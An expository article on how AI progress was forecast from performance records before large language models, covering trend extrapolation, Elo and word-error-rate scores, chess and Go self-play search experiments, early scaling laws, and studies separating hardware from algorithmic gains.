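# Forecasting AI progress from performance records before large language models

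## How performance records were turned into forecasts

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what machines will be able to do, and when. Many are based on performance records, such as ratings of chess programs, error rates of speech recognisers, scores of translation systems and the reports that companies file on test drives of self-driving cars. A forecaster orders the results by date, looks for a regular pattern and extends it into the future. From the 1950s until about 2020, people mostly did this for one narrow task at a time, because most AI programs did only one thing. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, have since changed what can be measured, but forecasters still use much of the older method.

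Research managers wanted such forecasts to estimate what resources the next improvement would require. If a speech recogniser makes fewer errors as its training recordings accumulate, the curve shows roughly how many hours of audio are needed to reach a lower error rate. Governments were concerned with employment. Miles Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argued that a single date for human-level AI is not enough to anticipate technological unemployment, which also depends on systems that fall short of human ability, exceed it or differ from it in kind. In a 2020 post on the efficiency of AI training, OpenAI argued more broadly that measurement could inform policy. Its data on computing power had already led it to suggest that governments fund more computing for universities, so that academics could reproduce and extend industry's research.

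Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected data on how fast algorithms had improved in fields from chess to factoring, mainly to help answer the older question of when machines would match people and what would happen next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, said in its announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* (2013), that the purpose was to shed light on an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long too. She also cautioned that the analogy might not hold, because machines beyond human intelligence would probably be more productive researchers than people and would attract far more investment.

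### From a table of scores to a date

The common procedure is trend extrapolation. The forecaster chooses a task and a way to score it, collects the best result for each year, fits a curve to the results, and finds the date when the curve reaches a chosen human score. A fixed task with a fixed scoring rule is called a benchmark, and the best score published on it up to a given date is the state of the art at that date.

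Each of these choices, including the choice of task, can bias the answer. Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, it is easier to measure how well a speech recogniser works in one setting than to measure the range of settings in which it works well, which is what users care about. She therefore expected progress on well-defined scores to overstate the progress that matters.

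The choice of records is also a problem, since people tend to write about fields that are moving unusually fast. Grace preferred competitions to histories assembled afterwards, because competition organisers pick the problems before anyone knows the results. Her data on programs for solving logic problems support this preference, since the retrospective surveys showed markedly faster progress than the competitions did.

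Earlier research on technology forecasting gives some general support for fitting a curve to performance records. *Modeling Progress in AI* drew on findings from this research that quantitative forecasts generally do better than qualitative ones, and that a simple exponential trend often describes improvement surprisingly well across very different technologies. The paper added that the right measure of progress, and the right variables to explain it, can be hard to find.

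Most forecasters plotted performance against calendar years. Performance improves because people spend money, build faster computers and collect data, so a trend against time assumes that all of this will continue at its old pace, which can be a large assumption. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing used to train AI systems doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than tenfold a year. A benchmark trend from those years reflects that growth, and improvement would probably slow if the growth did.

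A smooth curve also cannot represent sudden jumps in performance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, described discontinuous progress as a particular difficulty and noted that few people had tried to model AI progress at all. Most of the work up to then was simple extrapolation.

### Two scores: the Elo rating and the word error rate

Chess supplied the longest series of scores. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players, turns results against opponents of known strength into a number. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

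expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a lead of 200 points, University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) works the formula through to 0.7597, or about 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 gives 10/11, about 0.91. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* puts this last case as odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again.

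After a set of games, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the rating body chooses. A player rated 200 points above their opponents is expected to score about 7.6 points in ten games. If they score 7 and K is 10, they lose roughly 6 rating points.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. The rating of a program that has played only other programs therefore cannot safely be compared with the world champion's until programs and human players have competed against each other. Rating bodies also adjust their scales. In March 2024, according to the University at Buffalo, the international chess federation FIDE raised ratings below 2,000 to restore their predictive accuracy, and a player rated 1,000 moved to 1,400. This increase did not reflect an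 improvement in play.

Speech recognition has a more direct score. The word error rate compares a recogniser's output with a correct transcript:

word error rate = 100 × (substituted + inserted + omitted words) / (words in the correct transcript)

Suppose a speaker says "call me on Tuesday" and the machine writes "call me on a Thursday". It has inserted one word and substituted another, which makes two errors for four spoken words, an error rate of 50%. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, gives a harder example from a recorded telephone call, with ten errors for thirteen spoken words, a rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

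The score counts every word error equally, so the harmless stray "a" adds 25 points, the same as the "Thursday" error that ruins the appointment. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, researchers broadly agree that a weighted score would be better but have not found one that suits every application. Testers usually standardize both texts before comparing them, for instance by removing "um" and "uh" or treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same. Results from different years are comparable only if testers standardized the texts in the same way.

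Other fields had their own scores, such as top-5 error for image recognition (the share of images for which the right label is missing from a system's five best guesses) and BLEU for translation, which counts word sequences shared with human translations. Fifty Elo points and a two-point fall in word error rate have no common unit, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that efforts to put benchmark results in context still generally lack one. This probably explains part of the appeal of forecasting the year when machines match people, because that at least sounds like the same event in every field.

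### Why the choice of scale matters

Whether progress looks fast or slow depends partly on the units. Grace gives the example of a chess program whose speed doubles. She describes the number of positions it examines as growing exponentially, its Elo rating as growing linearly, and its search depth in plies (moves by one player) as growing logarithmically.

She cites an estimate that a program needs about six times the speed to search one ply deeper, and an experimental result that each extra ply added around 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000.

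| Speed, and positions examined per move | Search depth | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting depth | 1,400 |
| 6 times | 1 ply deeper | 1,600 |
| 36 times | 2 plies deeper | 1,800 |
| 216 times | 3 plies deeper | 2,000 |

On these numbers, each doubling of speed adds about 0.4 of a ply and 77 points. Depth and rating both rise by even steps with each doubling, and both look logarithmic if the horizontal axis shows speed, so Grace's three labels depend on switching axes partway. Her larger point still holds. If hardware doubles in speed on a regular schedule, the same machine will show exponential growth in positions searched and steady improvement in rating.

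No scale is correct for every purpose. Grace observed that progress in machine translation seemed to be slowing when measured by percentage accuracy, but that a point gained near 90% arguably makes the software more useful than a point gained near 30%. She might be right, because going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while going from 30% to 31% removes about one in seventy.

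The date a forecast gives can depend on whether the trend is fitted to error rates or to their logarithms. In a hypothetical speech benchmark, the best error rates in the annual tests from 2000 to 2004 were 30, 27, 25, 22 and 20%, and professional transcribers have an error rate of 5%. A straight line fitted to these results falls 2.5 points a year, stays within 0.3 points of every result, and first drops below 5% in the 2010 test. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the error rate assumes that errors shrink by a constant proportion, here just under 10% a year. The resulting curve is also within half a point of every result, but it doesn't reach human level until 2018.

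Five data points are too few to show which curve is right, and the eight-year gap comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The straight line predicts a negative error rate by 2012, which is impossible. Forecasters who use straight lines for error rates know that the trend must flatten eventually, but they assume it will reach the level they care about first.

### Human references and back-tests

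The 5% in that example is a human reference, the human score against which the forecaster compares the machine. In chess the natural choice was the world champion. Speech researchers could use a professional transcriber or an ordinary listener. For driving, most people had in mind the average motorist, although that average includes drunk and tired drivers. The choice of reference changes the forecast date. If ordinary listeners in the invented example have a 10% error rate, using them instead of professionals moves the straight-line forecast two years earlier, to 2008, and the logarithmic forecast seven years earlier, to 2011.

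A machine that reaches the human reference level has matched some people on one test. It is often still hard to tell what else the result shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% scored by human experts. The review calls the relationship between benchmark scores and general intelligence unclear.

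A forecaster can compare the two curves without waiting ten years by running a back-test, which means making the forecast with only the data that existed at some earlier date and then comparing it with what happened. Suppose the results on the invented benchmark for 2005, 2006 and 2007 were 18, 16.5 and 15%. Someone in 2007 could set those three results aside and fit both curves to the first five. The straight line would have predicted 12.3% for 2007 and the logarithmic fit 14.8%, which is much closer to the actual 15%.

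This kind of test provides useful evidence, though weaker than it looks. Success three years ahead is little evidence that a method will work ten years ahead. The person running the test also knows the outcome, and can try curves until one fits or pick a benchmark that became famous because progress on it was smooth. Forecasts published at the time and scored later avoid this second problem.

### Kinds of evidence

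The records behind these forecasts came from five kinds of work. Controlled experiments, such as matches between copies of one chess program running at different speeds, can isolate the effect of a single cause within the range tested. Long competition records show the pace of improvement over years or decades, but usually with several causes mixed together. Reports on systems in use, such as self-driving cars being tested, can show how machines cope with conditions that no test designer chose, though those conditions change from one report to the next. Surveys record what researchers expect, including for abilities that no benchmark covers, and anyone can check the answers once the dates have passed. Compilations gather results from many tasks so that readers can compare rates of progress, but they need to be kept up to date. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarises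 Grace's findings, includes a warning that the findings had not been updated for developments since 2013.

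## Chess programs tested against slower copies of themselves

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson tested how much a chess program gains by looking further ahead. He used Belle, a chess machine with custom hardware that he and Joe Condon had designed at Bell Laboratories. Thompson played copies of Belle against each other that were identical except that one searched more plies than the other. Different chess programs also vary in their opening knowledge, their judgement of positions and their bugs, so games between them are poor evidence about search alone. Copies of Belle shared all of these, so only search depth and luck could explain the score.

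A program of this kind searches legal moves and replies to a fixed depth, scores the final positions, and picks the move that holds up best against good replies. A typical position offers 30 to 40 moves, so the number of lines grows very fast with depth. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes a standard shortcut, alpha-beta search, which abandons a line once it is clear that a sensible opponent would avoid it. Because of this shortcut, searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper takes only about six times the work, a multiplier known as the branching factor.

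Thompson first tested search depths from three to eight plies, with each copy playing twenty games against one that searched one ply deeper. In the second experiment, which he and Condon published in 1983, every copy from four to nine plies played twenty games against every other, 300 games in all.

Reversing the Elo formula turns a match score into a rating difference. If s is the stronger side's share of the points, then

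rating difference = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

Belle searching three plies scored 4 out of 20 against Belle searching four. The four-ply version therefore scored 80%, which corresponds to a difference of about 240 rating points. Belle searching four plies scored 5.5 out of 20 against Belle searching five, a difference of about 170 rating points. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000), Ernst Heinz puts the average gain at 246 rating points per ply in the first experiment and 217 in the second.

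### Points per doubling and points per ply

Monroe Newborn, another early student of computer chess, had reached a similar figure by a different route. He compared the number of positions that various programs examined in three minutes with the ratings they earned in tournaments, and suggested that a program gains 100 points each time its speed doubles. With a branching factor of 5.5, one more ply costs log2(5.5), or about 2.46, doublings:

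points per ply = 100 × log2(5.5) ≈ 246

Condon and Thompson rounded this to 250 and found that it held for Belle between four and six plies. Newborn's data came from tournaments between different programs, so the agreement is some evidence that Thompson's result was not specific to Belle. However, twenty-game matches are too short to justify agreement this close, and the exact agreement with the first experiment's average must be partly luck.

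Grace cites a lower estimate from David Levy and Newborn of 200 points per ply, which equals 77 points per doubling of computer speed. This estimate and Newborn's rate of 100 points per doubling describe roughly the same experiments, but they produce different forecasts. If computers double in speed every two years, a program needs 10 years to gain 500 points at Newborn's rate and 13 years at the lower one.

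Levy and Newborn also argued from the historical record that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that eleven years of software improvements added almost nothing.

### The flattening, and Thompson's projection

Belle's gains from each further ply appeared to shrink above a rating of about 2,000, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. Regan places the change beyond a depth of seven plies. Newborn later published a curve of ratings against depth that stays almost straight until a rating of about 2,500. Everyone agreed that the curve must bend eventually, since no program can do better than perfect play, but they disagreed about how soon.

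The flattening probably did not come from plotting ratings against speed instead of its logarithm, because Condon and Thompson related ratings to plies. Each ply multiplies the work by about the same factor, so a logarithmic relationship between rating and speed would have given them a straight line.

In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled that in the early 1980s a doubling of computing power was worth about 100 points, and the curve was still too steep to show where it would flatten. He roughly calculated that a program would be world class at 12 or 13 plies, meaning that it could compete for the title but might not win it.

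Thompson guessed that Belle had played at about 2,300 when searching eight plies. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2,785. Closing that 485-point gap in four or five more plies takes only 97 to 121 points per ply, about half the gain shown in the Belle matches, so he seems to have expected much smaller gains per ply at greater depths. At 217 points per ply, Belle would have reached Fischer's level between 10 and 11 plies.

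The projection looks accurate in hindsight. Regan cites a chart by Hans Moravec that puts Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, at 13 plies. But Thompson was recalling the number eight years after that match, and a forecast remembered after the result deserves less credit than one recorded beforehand. Deep Blue also evaluated positions differently from Belle, so the depth at which it succeeded is an imperfect test of Belle's curve.

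Other teams drew opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Hans Berliner's group ran self-play matches with its machine Hitech and measured a gain of 195 points per ply, but concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The same year, Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which was building Deep Blue's predecessor, projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3,400. The groups disagreed about what would happen at depths nobody had yet tested, not about the measured gains. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections.

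### Why twenty games were not enough

By 1997 six more programs had played against handicapped copies of themselves. Heinz lists the results:

| Program | Published | Average gain in Elo | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 246 per ply | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 217 per ply | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | 156 per doubling of time | 32 or more |
| Hitech | 1990 | 195 per ply | 16 |
| Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 1990 | 232 per ply | 16 |
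| Zugzwang | 1994 | 109 per doubling of speed | 50 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 228 per ply | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 200 per ply | 80 |

The individual matches are very noisy, although their averages look consistent. If a player scores a share w of the points in n games, the standard error is √(w(1 − w)/n), and the true share lies within 1.96 standard errors of w with about 95% confidence. For the four-ply Belle's 16 points out of 20, this gives a range of 62 to 98%, or a rating advantage of about 90 to 640 Elo points. The range for the next match, between four and five plies, is 20 to 430 points. These results are consistent with a steady, falling or rising gain from each extra ply.

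In *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, Heinz (2000) applied this analysis to the published matches in chess, checkers and Othello. None demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence. He estimated that detecting the effect would take 400 games per program version, and that measuring it would take at least 1,000.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, reported that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent won about 80% of the points at every depth, while in Othello and checkers the benefit of an extra ply shrank as depth increased. They argued that the benefit shrank in chess too, but that the programs' many errors and long games against themselves hid the effect. Heinz found that the evidence supported the same conclusions for all three games, which leaves little reason to treat chess as an exception.

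He then ran an experiment of the size he had called for, using the commercial program Fritz 6. He first played 2,500 games between identical copies to check that the openings were fair, and White scored 51.4%. He followed these with seven matches, each between copies whose search depths differed by one ply.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
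| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply added less playing strength at the deep end of this range than at the shallow end, but he could not determine exactly how fast the gain shrank. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had suggested.

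According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth*, the programmer Ed Schröder objected to this way of measuring. He argued that one ply is a smaller relative advantage at depth 12 than at depth 6, so the fair comparison is 6 against 5 with 12 against 10. On that test Fritz shows no diminishing returns, since its last two steps add up to 185 points, more than the 159 for 6 against 5. Heinz's comparison is still the right one for a hardware forecast, because every ply multiplies the work by roughly the same factor. Going from 10 plies to 12 therefore takes two such multiplications, while going from 5 to 6 takes one.

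Other experiments counted how often a program changed its move when it searched deeper, instead of having it play games. Newborn reasoned in 1985 that when a program changes its move after searching one ply deeper, the new move should be better. He counted such changes for Belle on 447 positions, down to 11 plies, and the counts closely tracked Thompson's match results. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty to 14 plies on 347 positions. It still changed its move 15 to 17% of the time at each ply from 9 to 14. Heinz repeated the test with his own program, DarkThought, and found a rate of about 15% even at 16 plies.

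This looks like evidence against diminishing returns, but it is hard to reconcile with the Fritz matches unless the later changes improve play less. They probably do, and a count of changed moves would not show it, because it gives a switch between two nearly equal moves the same weight as the discovery of a winning sacrifice.

### What a doubling bought in later programs

Gains per ply from different decades are hard to compare because programmers kept finding ways to skip more of the search. Regan describes later techniques that cut the branching factor to below two. Schröder's program ProDeo had a factor of about two, so searching one more ply took one doubling of time, while Belle had needed about two and a half doublings. If each doubling gains 100 points, each ply gains about 250 points for Belle and 100 for ProDeo, so someone who saw only the per-ply figures might wrongly think that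 returns had collapsed.

In the forum discussion *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Schröder explained why doubling a program's speed still seemed to add 70 Elo points or more, as it had twenty years earlier, although programs had become about 1,000 points stronger. According to Schröder, each doubling added more plies than before, which made up for the lower value of each ply.

Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the program Komodo, supplied some unusually clean data in the same discussion. Komodo came in two versions that played identically, except that the 64-bit one ran almost exactly twice as fast as the 32-bit one. Both had ratings from games against many other programs. The faster version led by about 90 points when the programs had a few seconds per move, and by about 70 when they had ten times as long. Another participant, Kai Laskos, adjusted a formula from his own matches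 to fit these numbers:

gain per doubling ≈ 100 × t^(−0.15)

where t is the thinking time per move in seconds, before the doubling, on a processor of the day. It gives 94 points at 1.5 seconds and 67 at 15. For tournament games with three minutes per move it gives 46, but this is an extrapolation well beyond the data.

Tests over a wider range of speeds show a much larger decline in the rating gained from each doubling of speed. Houdini 3, a program from about 2013, gained 303 points when it went from examining 2,000 positions per move to 4,000, but only 79 when it went from 2 million to 4 million. In a 2021 experiment with Stockfish 8, the full-speed copy beat one with half the thinking time by only 14 points. That match lasted 100 games, too few to distinguish a 14-point advantage from no advantage, although longer matches at lower speeds confirmed the general pattern. The gain per doubling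 fell below 70 points at around 1 million positions per move for Stockfish and around 4 million for Houdini. Because the gain depends on both the program and its speed, forecasters can't use a single conversion from speed to rating for the next program.

### Opponents and draws

Self-play isolates the effect of search but may exaggerate it. Nerici (2003) pointed out in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed* that the copy that searches deeper sees everything the shallower one sees and a little more. A different opponent has different blind spots, and a few extra plies may not expose them. The 35 points in the title come from the Swedish rating list SSDF, in which programs on faster computers played a range of programs on slower ones. Nerici expected the gain against human players to be even smaller. Komodo's 70 to 90 points also came from games against varied opponents, so the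 size of the exaggeration is uncertain.

Draws distort the measurement in the other direction. In Heinz's matches the deeper copy's losses stayed near 11%, while draws rose from 30 to 52% and replaced wins. The decline is smaller if draws are left out. The deeper copy won 4.2 games for each loss when searching 6 plies against 5, and 3.0 when searching 12 against 11. Under the Elo formula, those ratios correspond to gains of 250 and 191 points, a fall of about a quarter, whereas the official gains fell by almost half. Much of the decline in Fritz's returns therefore came from the growing share of draws.

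Regan shows how draws can put a ceiling on ratings. Suppose a strong program could draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. It would then score at least 25%, so no opponent could earn a rating more than about 190 points above it by playing it. Checkers suggests how common draws can become between strong programs. Another participant in the Komodo discussion found a match online in which the checkers programs Cake and Kingsrow drew 620 of 624 games. At that level, extra computing power might still improve a program's play, but its Elo rating would hardly change.

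### Go programs

Go is a useful comparison because draws almost never happen under the usual scoring rules. Go programs of the late 2000s also searched differently from chess programs. They evaluated a move by playing out many partly random games from the resulting position and counting the wins, so the number of these playouts was a good measure of the computing power used.

Grace reports two such tests. In one, the program Pachi used more and more playouts per move against a different program, and successive doublings added fewer and fewer points. A 2008 project also doubled playouts repeatedly for MoGo, one of the best programs of its time, and the much weaker FatMan. FatMan needed 16 times as many playouts to match MoGo (1,024 against 64). From there, both gained about 100 points per doubling, with smaller gains from later doublings. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65%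 of its games against a copy with half the computing power.

Go programs also showed diminishing returns, and draws could not have caused them. Their gain per doubling was close to Newborn's figure for chess, but this may be a coincidence, since the two kinds of search have little in common.

### An early scaling law

Newborn's rule is a scaling law in the current sense, a regular mathematical relationship between the resources that go into an AI system and its performance. In 1978, James Gillogly had also plotted a chess program's strength against computing power on a logarithmic scale, which he called a "technology curve".

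The relationship becomes a power law if one replaces the rating r with a playing strength γ = 10^(r/400). A player's expected score is then their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If a program gains a points for each tenfold increase in computing power C, then

γ ∝ C^(a/400)

Under Newborn's rule of 100 rating points per doubling of speed, a tenfold increase in speed adds 332 points, so strength grew as roughly the 0.83 power of speed. With diminishing returns, this exponent shrinks as speed increases.

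Andy Jones (2021) ran a modern version of the experiment with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself and then guides a search. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied the board size and the computing power used for training. Elo ratings stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and levelled off at perfect play. While ratings were rising, a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games. The 500-point slope implies that the odds of winning grew as the ratio of the players' computing power raised to the exponent 1.25, which is higher than the exponent for the chess machine Belle.

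The slope was the same for every board size, according to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). At a fixed amount of computing power, performance also fell predictably as boards grew. Jones could therefore use small-board experiments that took little computing power to estimate the result of a larger-board experiment that would take much more. Thompson had no equivalent method and could learn how Belle would play at 12 plies only by having it search that deep.

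Most of the computing power in these curves went into training, whereas Thompson varied only the search during play. Jones found that the two could replace each other, so a player with less training could keep up by searching more. In a smaller set of results, the closest counterpart to the Belle matches, Jones trained a network once and then changed only the size of its search during games. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a smoothly bending curve to part of these results and predicted the rest accurately. This was a back-test, on a game small enough that strength could be measured against perfect play. Nobody knows how strong perfect play would be in chess, so Thompson could not tell how much further Belle could improve.

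## Experiments that separate better hardware from better programs

Thompson varied only how deep Belle searched. Chess programs in general gained from faster computers and better programming at the same time, and a rating list shows only the combined result. A forecaster needs to know how much each contributed, because hardware may reach its limits while programming keeps improving, or the other way round.

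The most direct way to separate the effects of better hardware and better programs is to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new computer. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT solvers are programs that look for true-or-false values of variables that meet every condition in a list (the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT). The team collected old computers from friends and asked colleagues for old source code, some of which had been lost. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver solved for each combination of old or new solvers and old or new computer.

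| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

The new computer alone added 20 problems and the new solvers alone added 33, but together they added 122. Hardware therefore gets credit for 20 of the 122 (16%) if the computer is upgraded first, but 89 (73%) if the solvers are upgraded first. Both calculations are correct, and the data don't favour either order.

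Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but the advantage for algorithms is slight. If a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solves it, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer each solve 124 problems.

How much better hardware helps also depends on the solver. With twenty years of hardware improvements, Grasp (1996) went from solving 73 problems to 76, while siege (2003) went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. The team suspects that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily for modern processors.

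Like tuning, an algorithm whose advantage grows with problem size can keep the shares from adding up. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs only n steps. A computer with time for a million steps can handle size 1,000 with the old algorithm and size 1 million with the new one. On a computer 10,000 times faster, the sizes are 100,000 and 10 billion. Separately, the faster computer multiplied the feasible size by 100 and the new algorithm by 1,000. Together they multiplied it by 10 million, not by the 100,000 that the product of the separate gains would give. Hardware and software have well-defined shares only if the new program cuts the work by the same factor on every problem. Their speedups then multiply, and the logarithms of the speedups add.

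### Grace's six fields

Grace had few experiments of this kind to draw on in 2013. Where programs had run on different computers, she estimated how much the hardware had contributed and credited algorithms with the rest. Her main finding was that algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total. AI Impacts repeats this estimate "with low confidence".

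| Field | Main data | Rate of progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Competitions, 2007–2011 | 5–15% less time per year | Nearly constant |
| Chess | Rating lists and historical estimates | About 50 Elo points per year | About half |
| Go | Server ratings and games against people | About one handicap stone per year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record factorisations | 5.5 digits per year | Unclear |
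| Physics simulation | Published speed comparisons | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Tests of commercial solvers | Speed doubled each year | Constant |
| Machine learning | Published accuracy scores | Steeply diminishing gains | Not separated |

The table has seven rows because Grace counted chess and Go as one field, game playing.

Software's contribution is estimated by subtracting hardware's contribution from the total gain, so any error in the hardware estimate causes an equal error in the software estimate. The chess row shows how large the effect can be. If computers double in speed every two years and a doubling is worth 50 rating points, hardware supplies 25 of the 50 points gained each year. At Newborn's 100 points per doubling, hardware supplies all 50, which leaves no contribution from better programs.

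The SAT data are better, because the competition organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009 and somewhat different ones in 2011. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests. She weighted the problems equally so that the few slowest would not determine the result. Solving time fell by 13% a year in the first interval and 36% in the second, or 19% overall. It fell by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% on those that had taken less than one second. On randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% at the easier end of each type and 29% at the harder end. These rates are mostly higher than the 5 to 15% in Grace's own summary, and she does not explain the difference.

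The largest number anyone had factored into primes grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. But the processor time used to set a record rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Some of the progress therefore came from people being willing to pay for more computing, and Grace could not work out how much came from better methods.

The physics figures come from a 2004 report in which David Keyes and colleagues argued for supporting large simulations. In its chart of fusion simulations, software had contributed about as much as hardware. According to the report, faster computers sped up one class of models of magnetic materials a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms sped them up a further ten-million-fold. Grace noted that Keyes and his colleagues had a reason to choose impressive examples.

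For the same reason, she advised readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic rather than representative. The solver developer João Marques-Silva, for example, had collected SAT problems to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996.

The headline range also fits some of her fields poorly. Mixed integer programming and the magnetic models improved much faster through algorithms than through hardware, and she could not usefully separate the two contributions for factoring or machine learning. The range is best read as a rough statement that algorithms and hardware had contributed on a similar scale.

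### Davis's plateaus

In machine learning, Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply over time. Programs that work out the grammar of sentences, for example, scored between 60 and 77% in 1989 and 90% in 1992, but only 93.2% in 2008. The tests differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

She quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who explained how gains shrink as work on a problem continues. A nearly trivial method often does fairly well. For example, a program that assumes a pronoun refers to the most recent noun that could fit is right perhaps 75 or 80% of the time. A moderate amount of work on obvious improvements then gives a noticeable gain. Huge data sets and elaborate statistics raise the score somewhat further, and after that, more of the same work brings smaller and smaller gains.

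Davis's main example was information extraction, or pulling facts out of news stories. FRUMP, a graduate student's program from 1979, got about 40% of the facts right. He thought that the best systems some 35 years later, after at least two decades of intensive research, had reached a percentage in the mid-60s. He added that the two figures came from quite different tests.

The levelling off comes partly from the percentage scale, as in machine translation. Davis made a stronger claim, that most systems levelled off well below human ability. His account of what happens while researchers keep refining one approach is persuasive, but it gives no way to tell when a different approach will arrive. Davis acknowledged that startling improvements sometimes occur, citing Geoffrey Hinton's then-recent success in image recognition. By 2017 AI Impacts was warning readers that progress in machine learning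 had sped up since Grace collected her data.

### Subtraction on the chess lists

In 2008 SSDF, a Swedish association that rates chess programs, changed its test computers. The new ones had processors that ran twice as fast, four times as many cores (units that work in parallel) and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The average program gained 120 rating points.

Grace divided these points using another list's ratings for versions of one program, Rybka. They suggested about 30 points for the move to 64 bits and 30 to 60 for each doubling of the number of processors. Four times as many cores is two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points:

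points left for processor speed = 120 − 30 − (60 to 120) = 30 to −30

A faster processor should not make a program weaker, so she gave the range as 0 to 30. Her numbers are not very close to the rule of thumb on chess forums, though she considered them so. That rule was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors. With 30 points for the 64-bit system, it predicts a gain of 170, not 120. Small errors in the larger items can easily exceed the remainder from such a subtraction.

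Deep Rybka 3, a strong new program, took the top of the SSDF list at about the same time as the hardware changed, so both contributed to the jump in the top rating. The top rating also jumped on two other lists that had kept the same hardware. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points larger, which supports the figure for the hardware's contribution.

Chess programs gained 200 points per additional ply from 1978 to 1989, and Levy and Newborn's account credited all of that gain to hardware. But as Grace noted, the best programs of those years were mostly rated above 2,000, where Belle's gains per ply had shrunk. If a ply was worth only 150 points at that level, for instance, a quarter of the improvement came from software. As direct evidence from later years that software matters, she pointed out that Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, on equivalent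 hardware.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tries to replace such subtraction with games. Its author first matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern version of Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. A player that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000, so the match couldn't show the size of the gap. The author then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Between those years, good home computers became about eight times faster at running Stockfish.

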